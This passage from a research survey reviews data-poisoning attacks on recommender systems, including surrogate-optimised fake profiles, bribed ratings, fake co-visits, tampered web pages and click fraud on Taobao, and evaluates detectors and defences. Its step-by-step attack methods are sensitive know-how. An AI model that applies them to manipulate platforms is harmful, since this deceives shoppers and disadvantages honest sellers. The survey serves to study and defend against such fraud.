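Σ zᵢ / √(k(u)·k(i)), summed over the items i that u has interacted with,

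where zᵢ is the item's vector from the previous round and k is a node's degree. Items get new vectors from their users in the same way. The model then combines the vectors from all rounds, for example as a weighted sum, and scores a user and an item by their inner product. Training adjusts only the vectors that the nodes start with.

Suppose an unpopular item has 5 real interactions and an attacker adds 10 fake ones. The attacker then controls two thirds of the item's neighbours. The attacker's share of the item's new vector can be larger still, because the formula gives more weight to users with few interactions. If each real user has 100 interactions and each fake user has 25, a real user's vector has a weight of 1/√(100·15), or 0.026, and a fake user's has a weight of 1/√(25·15), or 0.052. The fake users then supply 80% of the total weight.

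The attacker can't set the fake users' vectors directly, because the platform learns them during training. But accounts with similar histories tend to get similar vectors. If the attacker chooses filler items that a certain group of real users likes, the fake users will resemble that group and pull the target item's vector towards the group's vectors.

### Planning the attack on a surrogate

To find good filler items for a model they can't see, attackers usually train a surrogate. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, describe the standard procedure:

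1. Create some initial fake profiles and train the surrogate on the real and fake data together.
2. Calculate a loss that is low when real users' scores for the target are high compared with their scores for other items.
3. Calculate how the loss would change with each cell in the fake users' rows of the user-item table. An exact calculation, like a meta-gradient, follows each cell's effect through the surrogate's training.
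4. Adjust the cells to lower the loss. Then, for each fake user, round the N largest values to 1 and all others to 0.
5. Train the surrogate again and repeat.

For one user and one target, the loss is −log(e^t / Σe^s), where t is the target's score and the sum covers the scores s of all items. Suppose the shop sells only the lamp and the kettle, and Ana's scores are 2 for the lamp and 1 for the kettle. With the kettle as the target, the loss is 1.31. It falls to 0.69 if the kettle's score rises to 2.

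RevAdv, a 2020 attack that later studies often use as a baseline, calculates step 3 more accurately than earlier attacks did. Its surrogate is WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation that weights recorded interactions differently from blanks.

### Persuading real customers

An attacker may not need fake accounts. Wang, Liu and Shen consider a seller who sends vouchers to a few existing customers in return for positive ratings and must choose which customers to approach. In their main test, the seller knows the trained LightGCN model and the whole graph.

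Their method calculates how much each possible new rating would raise the target's score among real users and lower the scores of the items those users currently see. It leaves out users whose predicted interest in the target is below a threshold, because they are unlikely to see the item whatever the seller does, and their gradients mostly add noise. The researchers call this node masking. They also calculate gradients only for ratings of the target. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, this reduces the number of derivatives from 1.2 billion to about 30,000.

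The table shows how many users had the target among their top 50 recommendations, not counting those who received vouchers. The figures are averages over 30 very unpopular targets:

| Choice of customers | Gowalla, 7 new ratings: model fixed | Gowalla: model retrained | Yelp, 17 new ratings: model fixed | Yelp: model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 | 8.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Highest predicted interest | 9.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
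| Node masking | 41.4 | 23.4 | 60.6 | 23.1 |

Node masking reached about 60 times as many Gowalla users as random choice when the model stayed fixed, but less than three times as many after retraining. The retrained figures are more relevant to a platform that updates its model regularly. Even the 41 users reached in the fixed test are only 0.14% of the total, though seven vouchers is also a very small budget.

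Wang, Liu and Shen also tested the attack on three models that the seller couldn't see, and it still worked. But these were versions of LightGCN with different numbers of rounds and embedding lengths, so the test gives little evidence about whether the attack would transfer to other kinds of recommender. They left out RevAdv and similar attacks, saying that these apply only to matrix factorisation, but Xie and colleagues later used RevAdv against LightGCN with some success.

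### Contrastive training and unpopular items

Some GNN recommenders add contrastive training to make their embeddings more robust. This method makes two slightly altered versions of the graph or the embeddings, for example by dropping random edges or adding noise. It then trains the model to give each node similar vectors in both versions and to keep those vectors different from other nodes' vectors.

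Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, found that graph contrastive learning can make it easier to promote an item. They attacked LightGCN and several contrastive recommenders with random fake profiles. The contrastive models kept their overall accuracy, but the target items' hit ratios rose more than under plain LightGCN.

They explain this by the singular values of the embedding table. In LightGCN, a few large singular values account for most of the variation. Popular items and active users cluster together, while unpopular items lie at the edge, far from most users. Contrastive training spreads the nodes out and makes the singular values more even. This helps unpopular items reach more users, but it also helps an attacker, who usually wants to promote an unpopular item.

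They support this with an upper bound on the contrastive loss:

loss < N·max(σ′ⱼσ″ⱼ) − Σσ′ⱼσ″ⱼ + N·log N.

Here N is the number of users and items, and σ′ⱼ and σ″ⱼ are the j-th singular values of the two versions of the embedding table. The bound falls if the largest product shrinks and the others grow, which makes the singular values more even. But training can lower a loss without lowering an upper bound on it, and the proof assumes that the two versions have the same singular vectors. The singular values did become more even on all three datasets tested, which is stronger evidence than the proof.

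Two other studies offer a partial check. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, tested LightGCN and SimGCL, a contrastive model, with unpopular targets and fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. These are the hit ratios for lists of 50, before and after an attack with random profiles:

| Dataset | LightGCN | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|
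| MovieLens, 942 users | 1.01% → 1.70% | 2.90% → 3.68% |
| MovieLens, 6,038 users | 0.02% → 0.22% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Douban, 2,848 users | 0.01% → 0.09% | 0.01% → 1.08% |

The contrastive model's hit ratio rose more on all three datasets, but the difference was large only on Douban. Xie and colleagues didn't find this pattern. When they used RevAdv to promote unpopular films, the hit ratio rose by 0.32 percentage points for both LightGCN and SGL, another contrastive model. With targets of any popularity, it rose by 0.74 points for LightGCN and only 0.25 for SGL. Contrastive training seems to make models more vulnerable in some settings, but not in all.

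Wang, Gao and colleagues also designed an attack, CLeaR, to exploit the effect. It spreads the embeddings out further while raising the target's rank. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. With 1% fake users, its hit ratio was 1.1 to 2.3 times that of random profiles across four contrastive models and three datasets. The hit ratio reached 2.5% in one case on Epinions, a product review site, but never exceeded 0.4% on Douban or Gowalla.

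### Promoting one item through another

One per cent of a large platform's users can mean thousands of accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to use far fewer by promoting a second item, the trigger, which is easier to recommend. For example, if campers rarely buy kettles but readily buy lamps, a kettle maker can create accounts that buy both, so that the recommender associates the kettle with the lamp.

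The attacker trains a WRMF surrogate on half of the data. For each possible trigger, the program runs one step of an attack and records how much the loss falls, then picks the item with the largest drop. It puts the trigger and the target in the same fake profiles, and chooses the remaining items by minimising

α · (target's loss) + (1 − α) · (trigger's loss).

Mao and colleagues set α at 0.5, but values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results. Checking only the 500 most popular books as possible triggers, instead of every book, cut the search from about 3.4 hours to eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

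The victims were WRMF and two autoencoders, neural networks that compress a row or column of the user-item table and then reconstruct it. None was a GNN. The table gives hit ratios for lists of 20 among a selected group of users, with WRMF and with Mult-VAE, one of the autoencoders:

| Dataset | Fake accounts | WRMF: no attack | WRMF: RevAdv | WRMF: IndirectAD | Mult-VAE: no attack | Mult-VAE: RevAdv | Mult-VAE: IndirectAD |
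|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.76% |
| Amazon art supplies | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.78% |
| Steam games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% | 0% | 0.12% | 0.94% |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% | 6.41% | 6.41% | 6.72% |

Ten accounts were enough to reach some users, but only a few. The hit ratios for books are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a group of 1,050 users, so 1.14% would be 12 people. These users also had similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues chose the target users at random, the hit ratio fell to 0.40%.

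The film results are less convincing. With no attack, the hit ratio for WRMF was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in another, so differences of half a point can arise by chance. The attack's gain with a single fake account was smaller than that.

RevAdv also did better in a later test in the same study. Its hit ratio on books with randomly chosen users was 0.31%, up from 0% in an earlier test with apparently the same set-up. IndirectAD reached 0.74% in the later test. With half as many fake accounts, RevAdv reached 0.15% and IndirectAD 0.19%, too close to show a clear advantage.

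The link between target and trigger may also make the attack easier to detect. A simple detector that looks for items often occurring together distinguished the attack's fake profiles from real ones with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for RevAdv's fake profiles. Putting both items in only 30% of the fake profiles lowered the AUC to 0.61, but it also cut the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%. A published detector had an AUC of at most 0.22, so it usually rated the fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. A defender who knew this could reverse its ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78 in the same cases.

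### Generating profiles with a diffusion model

Qiao and colleagues' attack, DLDA, generates fake users with a diffusion model instead of optimising each one. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct data from noisy copies, and can then turn pure noise into new examples.

DLDA first trains a recommender such as LightGCN on a quarter of the interactions to get embedding vectors for users and items. The diffusion model then learns to generate similar user vectors, guided by the vectors of the target and of a real user who interacted with it. An extra term in the loss pushes the generated users apart so that they don't form an obvious cluster. To turn a vector into a profile, the program chooses the number of interactions at random, picks the items that best match the vector, and adds the target items. The attack doesn't need to differentiate through a recommender's training, but it still relies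 on a stand-in for the real model.

DLDA had the highest hit ratio for unpopular targets in all 15 combinations of five recommenders and three datasets. Its hit ratio was 1% to 160% higher than that of the best earlier attack. Against LightGCN on the larger MovieLens dataset, it reached 0.30% of the 6,038 users (about 18 people), compared with 0.26% (about 16) for the best alternative and 0.22% (about 13) for random profiles. The largest relative gain was against EGCF, a GNN recommender, on Douban, where the hit ratio rose from 0.70% to 1.82%, or from about 20 people to 52.

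These figures need some caution. For many of the attacks on Douban and the larger MovieLens dataset, the published table shows a higher NDCG than hit ratio. NDCG gives more credit to targets nearer the top of the list. Under the usual definitions, it cannot exceed the hit ratio if a hit means that at least one target appears on the list.

DLDA's fake users are also closer to the average user than real users are, and they vary less, which a platform could notice. On one measure of distance from the average user, real users had a mean of 1.63 and a variance of 0.35, while the fake users had a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 0.03. A detector that looks for outliers would probably miss the fake users, but one that looks for groups of unusually average accounts might catch them.

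### Poison for an unknown model

Fake profiles can work well on the surrogate because they exploit details of it that other models don't share. Xie and colleagues try to avoid this with SharpAP, an addition to existing attacks. After training the surrogate, the program shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the fake profiles against this less favourable model.

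If L is the attack loss on the surrogate and g is the length of its gradient with respect to the surrogate's parameters, a shift of size ε in those parameters raises the loss to about L + ε·g. Suppose one set of profiles has a loss of 1.0 and a gradient of length 10, and another has a loss of 1.1 and a gradient of length 2. An ordinary attack selects the first set because its loss is lower. With ε = 0.05, the losses after the shift are about 1.5 and 1.2, so SharpAP selects the second. The extra step added about 4% to the running time of RevAdv.

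Xie and colleagues prove that this limits the attack loss on any victim whose parameters are within ε of the surrogate's. Real victims probably do not meet this condition. Rotating all the embeddings together can move the parameters a long way without changing any inner products, so even two models that make identical recommendations can be far apart. The case for SharpAP therefore depends on the experiments.

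The main tests gave the attacker all the real interactions but not the victim's algorithm. Fake users equalled 1% of the real ones, or about 60 accounts on MovieLens. A hit means that at least one of five target items appears among a real user's top 20:

| Victim | No attack | Random profiles | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (also the surrogate) | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
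| BPR (matrix factorisation) | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL (contrastive) | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL (contrastive) | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

SharpAP helped less on the surrogate than on any other model, as intended. It also improved four other attacks. The paper highlights gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, but these are relative to no attack. Relative to RevAdv alone, the gains are 30% and 5%.

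The benefit was much smaller in absolute terms on a dataset of Amazon books with 52,643 users. Against LightGCN, 526 fake accounts with up to 57 interactions each raised the hit ratio from 0.158% to 0.170% with RevAdv and to 0.188% with SharpAP. The number of people reached rose from 83 to 90 and 99 respectively, so each extra person required more than 30 fake accounts. On MovieLens, 60 accounts reached about 135 extra people. Increasing the share of fake users from 1% to 9% strengthened the attacks on both MovieLens and Gowalla, but more so on MovieLens. Xie and colleagues suggest that items get into the top ten more easily on MovieLens because it has 3,232 items, while Gowalla has 14,007.

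The choice of surrogate also matters. When Xie and colleagues planned RevAdv on LightGCN instead of WRMF, its hit ratio rose from 4.9% to 5.3% against LightGCN but fell against WRMF and BPR. SharpAP still helped in this test. At least some of the published numbers may be wrong, because SharpAP's hit ratios for WRMF and BPR are identical with both surrogates, and the figure for SimGCL with no attack is 2.4% in one table and 1.5% in the other.

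Xie and colleagues then tested three defences on MovieLens. One removes suspected fake users, another adds fake users of its own during training, and the third perturbs the embeddings during training. These are the hit ratios for lists of ten:

| Victim and attack | No defence | Removing suspects | Adding fake users | Perturbing embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
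| BPR, with SharpAP | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| LightGCN, with SharpAP | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Even under the best defence, SharpAP had a higher hit ratio than RevAdv with no defence. But the results don't include the hit ratio without an attack, so a fall from 2.59% to 2.16% could mean that the defence removed most of the attacker's gain or only a small part of it.

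### How much data an attacker needs

The attackers in these studies know less about the victim's algorithm than Fang and colleagues' attacker does, but most still have a great deal of data. Xie and colleagues give the attacker all the real interactions, Mao and colleagues half, and Qiao and colleagues a random quarter. The studies use different targets and budgets, so comparing their results can't show how much having less data weakens an attack.

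A real attacker would also have trouble getting a random sample. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues studied an attacker who starts with nothing and collects public ratings with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. On a site that publishes reviews, an item's page leads to its reviewers, and a reviewer's page leads to other items. The site may block the crawler's address or present tests that are hard for software to pass, so the attacker must learn as much as possible from a limited number of pages.

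One crawling strategy is to visit the known page with the most links from pages already seen. Aiolli and colleagues improved on it by accounting for how sites display their items. They evaluated the crawler by how well the attacker could use its data to identify each user's or item's nearest neighbours. The attacker recovered up to 90% of these neighbours on a small dataset and up to 65% on a medium-sized one.

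The crawled data was usually not enough for an effective attack with standard fake profiles, although some attacks could work on the smaller datasets. The target was a neighbourhood recommender, so the result may not apply to neural ones. An optimised attack might also make better use of the same data. A competitor could still learn a lot about a shop's customers from such a crawl.

An attacker with no interaction data can still create random profiles, which require only a list of items. Xie and colleagues found that these had almost no effect on MovieLens. Qiao and colleagues tested a similar version of the dataset and found that random profiles raised LightGCN's hit ratio from 0.02% to 0.22%, while the best attack with a quarter of the data reached only 0.30%. The results may differ partly because Qiao and colleagues chose only unpopular targets, which start with almost no exposure. In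 their tests, most of the gain came from including the target in fake profiles, and little came from knowledge of real users.

### Baselines in different studies

Attacks often look weaker when other researchers test them. In their own experiments on Douban, Wang, Gao and colleagues found that CLeaR beat random profiles on all four contrastive models. When Qiao and colleagues used CLeaR as a baseline against SimGCL on Douban, it reached 0.48% of users, compared with 1.08% for random profiles. CLeaR was designed for an attacker who knows the victim's parameters, whereas Qiao and colleagues trained the attack models on a quarter of the data. Their comparison is reasonable for an attacker without inside knowledge, but it doesn't show that CLeaR is weak in the setting it was designed for.

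New attacks can also benefit from tuning that their baselines don't get. Xie and colleagues tried five values of ε and settled on 0.05, but they don't describe a similar search for RevAdv. They kept the surrogate's training settings the same as in earlier work. They illustrate the choice of ε with results against LightGCN, one of the victims, but a real attacker couldn't measure success on the victim before choosing. SharpAP also improved other attacks, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but an attacker who has only the surrogate may not get all of it.

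## Field tests and records from commercial platforms

A few researchers have tested attacks on live services, and platforms have released some data on the manipulation they detect. In the laboratory, researchers train the recommender themselves and can measure exactly what an attack changes. This is harder on a live service because outsiders don't know the algorithm, the platform may discard suspicious activity, and real users keep changing the graph.

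### Fake co-visits

Many shopping and video sites show related items beside the one a visitor is viewing. Some choose these items using a co-visitation graph, in which each node is an item and each edge joins two items that people have viewed in the same session. A node's weight is the item's view count, and an edge's weight is the number of times people have viewed the two items together. The edge weight resembles a common-neighbours score because it counts the visitors two items share.

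Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked such lists by adding false co-visits. The recommender in their model ranks the candidates for item i's list by

wᵢⱼ / f(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of co-visits of items i and j, wᵢ and wⱼ are their view counts, and f corrects for popularity. For YouTube, they take f to be the product of the two view counts. An item must also reach a minimum number of views, the popularity threshold, before it can appear on a list.

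Suppose the tent's page has room for one recommendation. The lamp has 40 views, 12 of them together with the tent, and the kettle has 20 views, four of them with the tent. The tent's own views affect both candidates equally, so the ranking depends only on the ratios, which are 12/40 = 0.30 for the lamp and 4/20 = 0.20 for the kettle, and the page shows the lamp. Three fake co-visits of the tent and the kettle raise the kettle's ratio to 7/23, or 0.304, and the kettle replaces the lamp. Without a popularity threshold, an item with no views would reach a ratio of 1 after one fake co-visit.

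The attacker wants as many visitors as possible to see the target item, and has to decide which pages to attack and how many fake co-visits to spend on each. Yang and colleagues call the attacked pages anchor items and express the decision as a constrained linear optimisation problem. In simplified form, it is to

maximise Σ pᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B.

Here pᵢ is the share of visitors who view anchor i, cᵢ is the number of fake co-visits needed to get the target onto its list, and B is the budget. xᵢ is 1 if the attacker attacks anchor i and 0 otherwise. Suppose B is 30, and the tent's page gets 10% of visitors and needs 25 fake co-visits, the stove's gets 6% and needs 12, and the lamp's gets 5% and needs 15. The best plan is to attack the stove's and lamp's pages, which together reach 11% of visitors with 27 co-visits, and skip the tent's, even though it is the busiest. To demote an item,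 the attacker promotes others above it on the lists where it appears.

An insider could see what an attack requires directly from the co-visitation graph, but outsiders have to estimate it. They can see recommendation lists and view counts on YouTube, but only the lists on Amazon and eBay.

Yang and colleagues first used synthetic data to test how the results of their attack depend on the attacker's knowledge, the structure of the graph and the number of fake co-visits. They then tried the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, in cycles of 48 to 72 hours over about 21 days. They report that it was effective on both the synthetic data and the live services. Fang and colleagues later used it as a baseline in laboratory tests on a different kind of recommender.

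### Showing coarser view counts

As one countermeasure, Yang and colleagues propose rounding down the view counts that the site displays. A video with 3,827 views would show "3500+" if the site rounds to multiples of 500, or "2000+" if it rounds to multiples of 2,000. The true number could be anything from 3,500 to 3,999 in the first case, and from 2,000 to 3,999 in the second. An attacker who can't work out how many fake co-visits a page needs will waste some or make too few.

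This makes attacks harder to plan but doesn't block them, because the recommendation lists remain public and an attacker can still add co-visits until the target appears in them. Yang and colleagues also suggest counting only co-visits by registered users, which would force the attacker to obtain accounts.

### False visits through tampered web pages

An attacker can also make other people's browsers create the false edges. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied attackers who control a Wi-Fi hotspot, router or proxy server. When someone on that connection opens an unencrypted web page, the attacker adds hidden code that makes the browser visit two items on a video site or online shop in the background. The attack works even if the video site or shop uses encryption, because the attacker tampers with a different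 site's page. The visits appear to come from a real person, who may be logged in.

Zhang and colleagues built working versions on all three kinds of device, but for ethical reasons they did not use them on the public. They generated the co-visits in their tests with their own program, so the results show how the recommenders respond to false visits but not how many victims an attacker could reach. Most websites now encrypt their pages, which prevents this kind of tampering.

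To choose anchors, they collected public data from four services, ranging from over 1,000 restaurants on Yelp to over 44,000 products on Taobao, and trained classifiers to predict whether one item appears on another's list. On every service, the most useful clue was the number of recommendations that the two items' lists had in common, which is another form of common neighbours. They then chose target items at random and paired each with a similar anchor whose list didn't yet include it. The tests mostly lasted a week. The table shows how often the target got onto the anchor's list:

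| Service | Places on the list | Anonymous visits: shown to everyone | Logged-in visits: shown to that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market (China) | 7 | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao (China) | 5 | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 20 | 7 of 100 | 68% on average |
| Yelp | 3 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The same kind of attack therefore almost always worked on one service and almost never on another. Yang and colleagues had demonstrated their attack on Yelp and other services, but two years later Zhang and colleagues couldn't promote a single restaurant on Yelp for all users. Yelp may have changed in the meantime, or the different targets and anchors may explain the result. Having no successes in only 50 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

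On YouTube, the anchors had an average of 2.4 million views, but the seven on which the attack succeeded averaged only 75,700. This suggests that less popular pages are easier to attack, though seven is a small sample. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that YouTube filtered out some of the fake visits. Comments and likes were more effective than visits alone. After nine accounts had liked and commented on both videos in each of 100 pairs, 15 of the targets appeared on their anchors' lists for all users.

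Getting an item onto a recommendation list may bring an attacker little benefit. On Taobao, the attack succeeded on the pages of products that had sold an average of 0.8 units each, so few shoppers would have seen the promoted item. Zhang and colleagues also note that the Taobao list shows only products from the same seller, so an attacker couldn't use it to appear beside a rival's bestseller. They didn't measure whether any of the promoted items gained real views or sales.

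Some targets might also have appeared without an attack. Zhang and colleagues chose anchors similar to the targets, and recommendation lists change from week to week. They confirmed that each target was absent at the start, but they report no comparison with similar pairs that they didn't attack. This matters most for YouTube, where a few chance appearances could account for much of the 7%. Such appearances are unlikely to explain the 82% on the app market, where most of the successes came within the first two days.

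### Coattail-riding on Taobao

Fraudsters on Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, have used a similar method for profit. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call it the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. A group of accounts clicks on popular products and on a low-quality one, so that the recommender treats the products as related and shows the low-quality one to people interested in the popular ones. The laboratory attack by Mao and colleagues works similarly, because every fake profile contains both the target and an item that is easier to recommend.

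Li and colleagues said nobody had previously studied how to detect this fraud. Their method uses only the pattern of clicks to look for groups of users who have nearly all clicked on the same group of products.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, added such data in a detector called GFDN, which combines a GNN with a search for communities of fraudsters. Several members of the team worked at Alibaba, and they tested the detector on two graphs of customers and products:

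| | Taobao graph | Competition graph |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 996,090 | 532,345 |
| Products | 381,611 | 239,840 |
| Edges | 3,085,653 | 1,050,000 |
| Labelled fraudulent | 0.62% | 2.86% |
| Labelled legitimate | 3.53% | 11.43% |

About 19,000 edges in the Taobao graph are labelled fraudulent. Almost 96% of the graph's edges have no label and may include more fraud, so we can't conclude from the labels that 0.62% of all clicks on Taobao are fraudulent.

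The fraud labels came from three sources. Taobao's own experts labelled clicks by hand, which is accurate but slow. The team also searched for dense groups of customers and products, and gave the experts data on timing and other attributes to help them judge the clicks. Here the team labelled clicks as fraudulent even if the experts weren't fully convinced. Finally, it hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under its own rules, which was expensive but left no doubt about the labels.

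GFDN's inputs include whether each customer and product belongs to various (α, β)-cores. To find such a core, a program repeatedly removes customers with fewer than α edges and products with fewer than β until no such customers or products remain. In the graph of four shoppers, setting α and β to 2 removes the kettle, which only Dan bought, and then Dan, who has only the tent left. Fraudsters tend to remain in the core because they click on many products in the same small set.

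Yu and colleagues compared GFDN with several other methods, including the one from 2021 and a simple rule that flags every edge in a well-chosen core. In the table, precision is the share of flagged edges that were labelled fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent edges that the method flagged:

| Method | Taobao: precision | Taobao: recall | Competition: precision | Competition: recall |
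|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDN | 93% | 98% | 62% | 88% |
| Core rule | 84% | 78% | 51% | 84% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 48% | 100% | 39% | 62% |

These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The test set is a random tenth of the labelled edges, so clicks by the same group of fraudsters can be in both the training and the test data. Spotting a new group would be harder. The labels also favour detectors that look for dense groups, because the team found some of the fraud that way. The team also labelled every edge as legitimate if the customer or the product had no other edges, so a fraudster who clicked only once would count as honest.

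Precision would also be lower on the whole graph. About 15% of the labelled Taobao edges are fraudulent, so a precision of 93% means GFDN wrongly flags about 1.4% of legitimate edges. If only 0.62% of all edges were fraudulent and the error rates stayed the same, about 70% of the flagged edges would be legitimate. Taobao would then need to check flagged clicks before punishing anyone.

Fake purchases are also a problem. Digital Commerce 360 quoted Yu Weimin, an Alibaba vice president, as saying that 1.2 million sellers had faked 500 million transactions in 2013, worth 10 billion yuan ($1.61 billion). Those figures average about 420 fake sales per seller, at 20 yuan each. Sellers may have faked them mainly to improve their sales figures and reputation, but each fake sale would also add a false edge to a graph of purchases.

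### What fake accounts cost

The laboratory attacks on recommenders used between one and several hundred fake accounts. Most platforms try to deter fake accounts by sending a code to the user's phone, but sellers offer phone numbers that receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index of daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, one verification costs an average of 12 US cents for Amazon, 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 8 for Facebook and Shopify. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

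At 12 cents per account, the laboratory attacks on Amazon data would have cost very little. The table compares four of them, with the number of extra people who had a target item among their top recommendations:

| Attack | Fake accounts | Verification cost | Extra people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, books | 10 | $1.20 | about 12 |
| Fang and colleagues, unpopular videos, 1% fake users | 51 | $6 | about 290 |
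| Fang and colleagues, unpopular videos, 5% fake users | 254 | $30 | about 1,440 |
| Xie and colleagues, books | 526 | $63 | about 16 |

The cost per person ranges from two cents to about four dollars, so cheap accounts don't guarantee cheap promotion. A seller who pays four dollars for each person who might see a book would probably do better to buy advertisements. The studies differ in their recommenders, targets and list lengths, so these costs don't show which attack is best.

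These totals are small partly because the datasets are small. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% is a million accounts, and verifying them would cost $120,000 if such a large order didn't raise the price. Some laboratory experiments use a far larger share of fake accounts than 1%. In a separate simulation of fake ratings, Yu and colleagues made 30% of the accounts fake.

Besides paying for verification, the attacker has to keep the accounts from being detected and may have to pay for purchases before the platform accepts their ratings. Verification prices vary by country. The University of Cambridge, where the index was developed, reports that verifying an account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom during the year to July 2025, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face stricter identity checks. At the Japanese price,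 verifying 51 accounts would cost about $250.

A NATO-affiliated research centre found in 2022–2023 that €10 could buy 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to the website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index. Buying views for one video raises its view count but doesn't necessarily link it to another video, so these prices don't show what a fake co-visit would cost.

### What removal figures count

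Platforms remove far more fake accounts than any laboratory attack uses. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026, about 150,000 a day, and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts at sign-up. An attacker therefore has to expect to lose accounts, but the figures don't show how likely a particular fake account is to survive, because nobody knows how many the platform missed. A rise in removals could mean more fake accounts or better detection.

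Digi.no's *3,7 millioner svindelkontoer er fjernet fra Facebook og Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta removed over 3.6 million accounts linked to scams in July 2026, most of them inactive and without content. Such accounts can add few edges, if any, to a recommender's graph, so many of them may never have influenced a recommendation. In *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, Antipov (2026) makes a related complaint about TikTok's reports, that platforms delete fake likes and spam by the billion but there is almost no precise data on what influence operations achieve.

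### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of an attack, a researcher has to compare what users saw with what they would have seen without it. In the laboratory, this requires training the recommender twice, with and without the fake data. On a live service, outsiders see only the recommendations the service made. They could estimate what it would have recommended without the attack by leaving some similar pairs of items unattacked and counting how many targets the service recommends anyway. But a result from one year may not hold in the next, because services keep changing their algorithms and filters.

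Platforms such as Taobao could better estimate how many shoppers the fraud reached by deleting the clicks that their experts labelled as fraudulent, running the recommender again and comparing the lists. The attacks by hired buyers and sellers would be especially useful because the platform knows exactly which clicks were fake. Yu and colleagues used these attacks only to train and test a detector, so their results don't include such an estimate.

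Even this comparison would miss real clicks that a fake promotion attracted, because they would stay in the graph, and fraud that the platform hasn't found and so can't delete. Taobao's labels came partly from a search for dense groups, so the clicks of fraudsters who spread their activity across many accounts and products are more likely to be among the 96% of edges without a label.

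## Tests of defences and repeat tests of attacks

Platforms such as Taobao can confirm only a small part of the fraud in their graphs, so a defence has to work without a complete list of the fake edges. Researchers have tried detecting fake users, removing suspicious edges, and training the model to tolerate manipulation. Each approach depends on an assumption about how attackers behave, and an attacker who knows the assumption can behave differently.

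### Finding fake users

The detector that Fang and colleagues tested removed every suspect, including hundreds of real users. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, proposed a gentler method called GraphRfi, which keeps suspects but gives their ratings less weight. It trains a GNN recommender together with a classifier that estimates each user's probability p of being genuine, and minimises

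average of p·(predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ·(classifier's error).

If a fake account gives a kettle five stars and the model predicts two, the squared error is 9. Weighted by p = 0.1, the error contributes only 0.9, so the rating has little influence on the model. The classifier uses behaviour such as how varied a user's ratings are and the number of days between the first and last. It also uses the recommender's average error for that user, on the assumption that genuine tastes are more predictable, which could count against real people with unusual tastes.

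On Yelp reviews, GraphRfi's prediction error was 0.8% lower than matrix factorisation's when the training data contained no fraudsters, and 15.5% lower when it contained all of them. These figures measure the accuracy of predicted ratings, not how many people see a promoted item.

The detection results are harder to interpret. In the Amazon film data, a reviewer counted as a fraudster if less than 30% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", so an honest but unhelpful reviewer would get the same label as a paid one. The classifier's inputs also include the ratio of helpful to unhelpful votes, which nearly determines the label. Its 97% precision on these data is therefore little evidence that it can detect fraud.

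GraphRfi also needs a list of known fraudsters to learn from. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested it with an incomplete list. They injected fake users and labelled some of them as normal, as if the platform had missed them. During training, the suspicion scores of these accounts kept falling until they were close to those of real users. The classifier had learned to reproduce its labels, so the accounts that the platform missed ended up with almost full weight.

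Their repaired version, PDR, treats each label as a guess that training can revise. Suppose an account labelled normal starts with a 10% chance of being fake, and the classifier later estimates the chance at 90%. With an update rate of 0.2, PDR raises the starting value to 0.8·10% + 0.2·90% = 26% and continues training.

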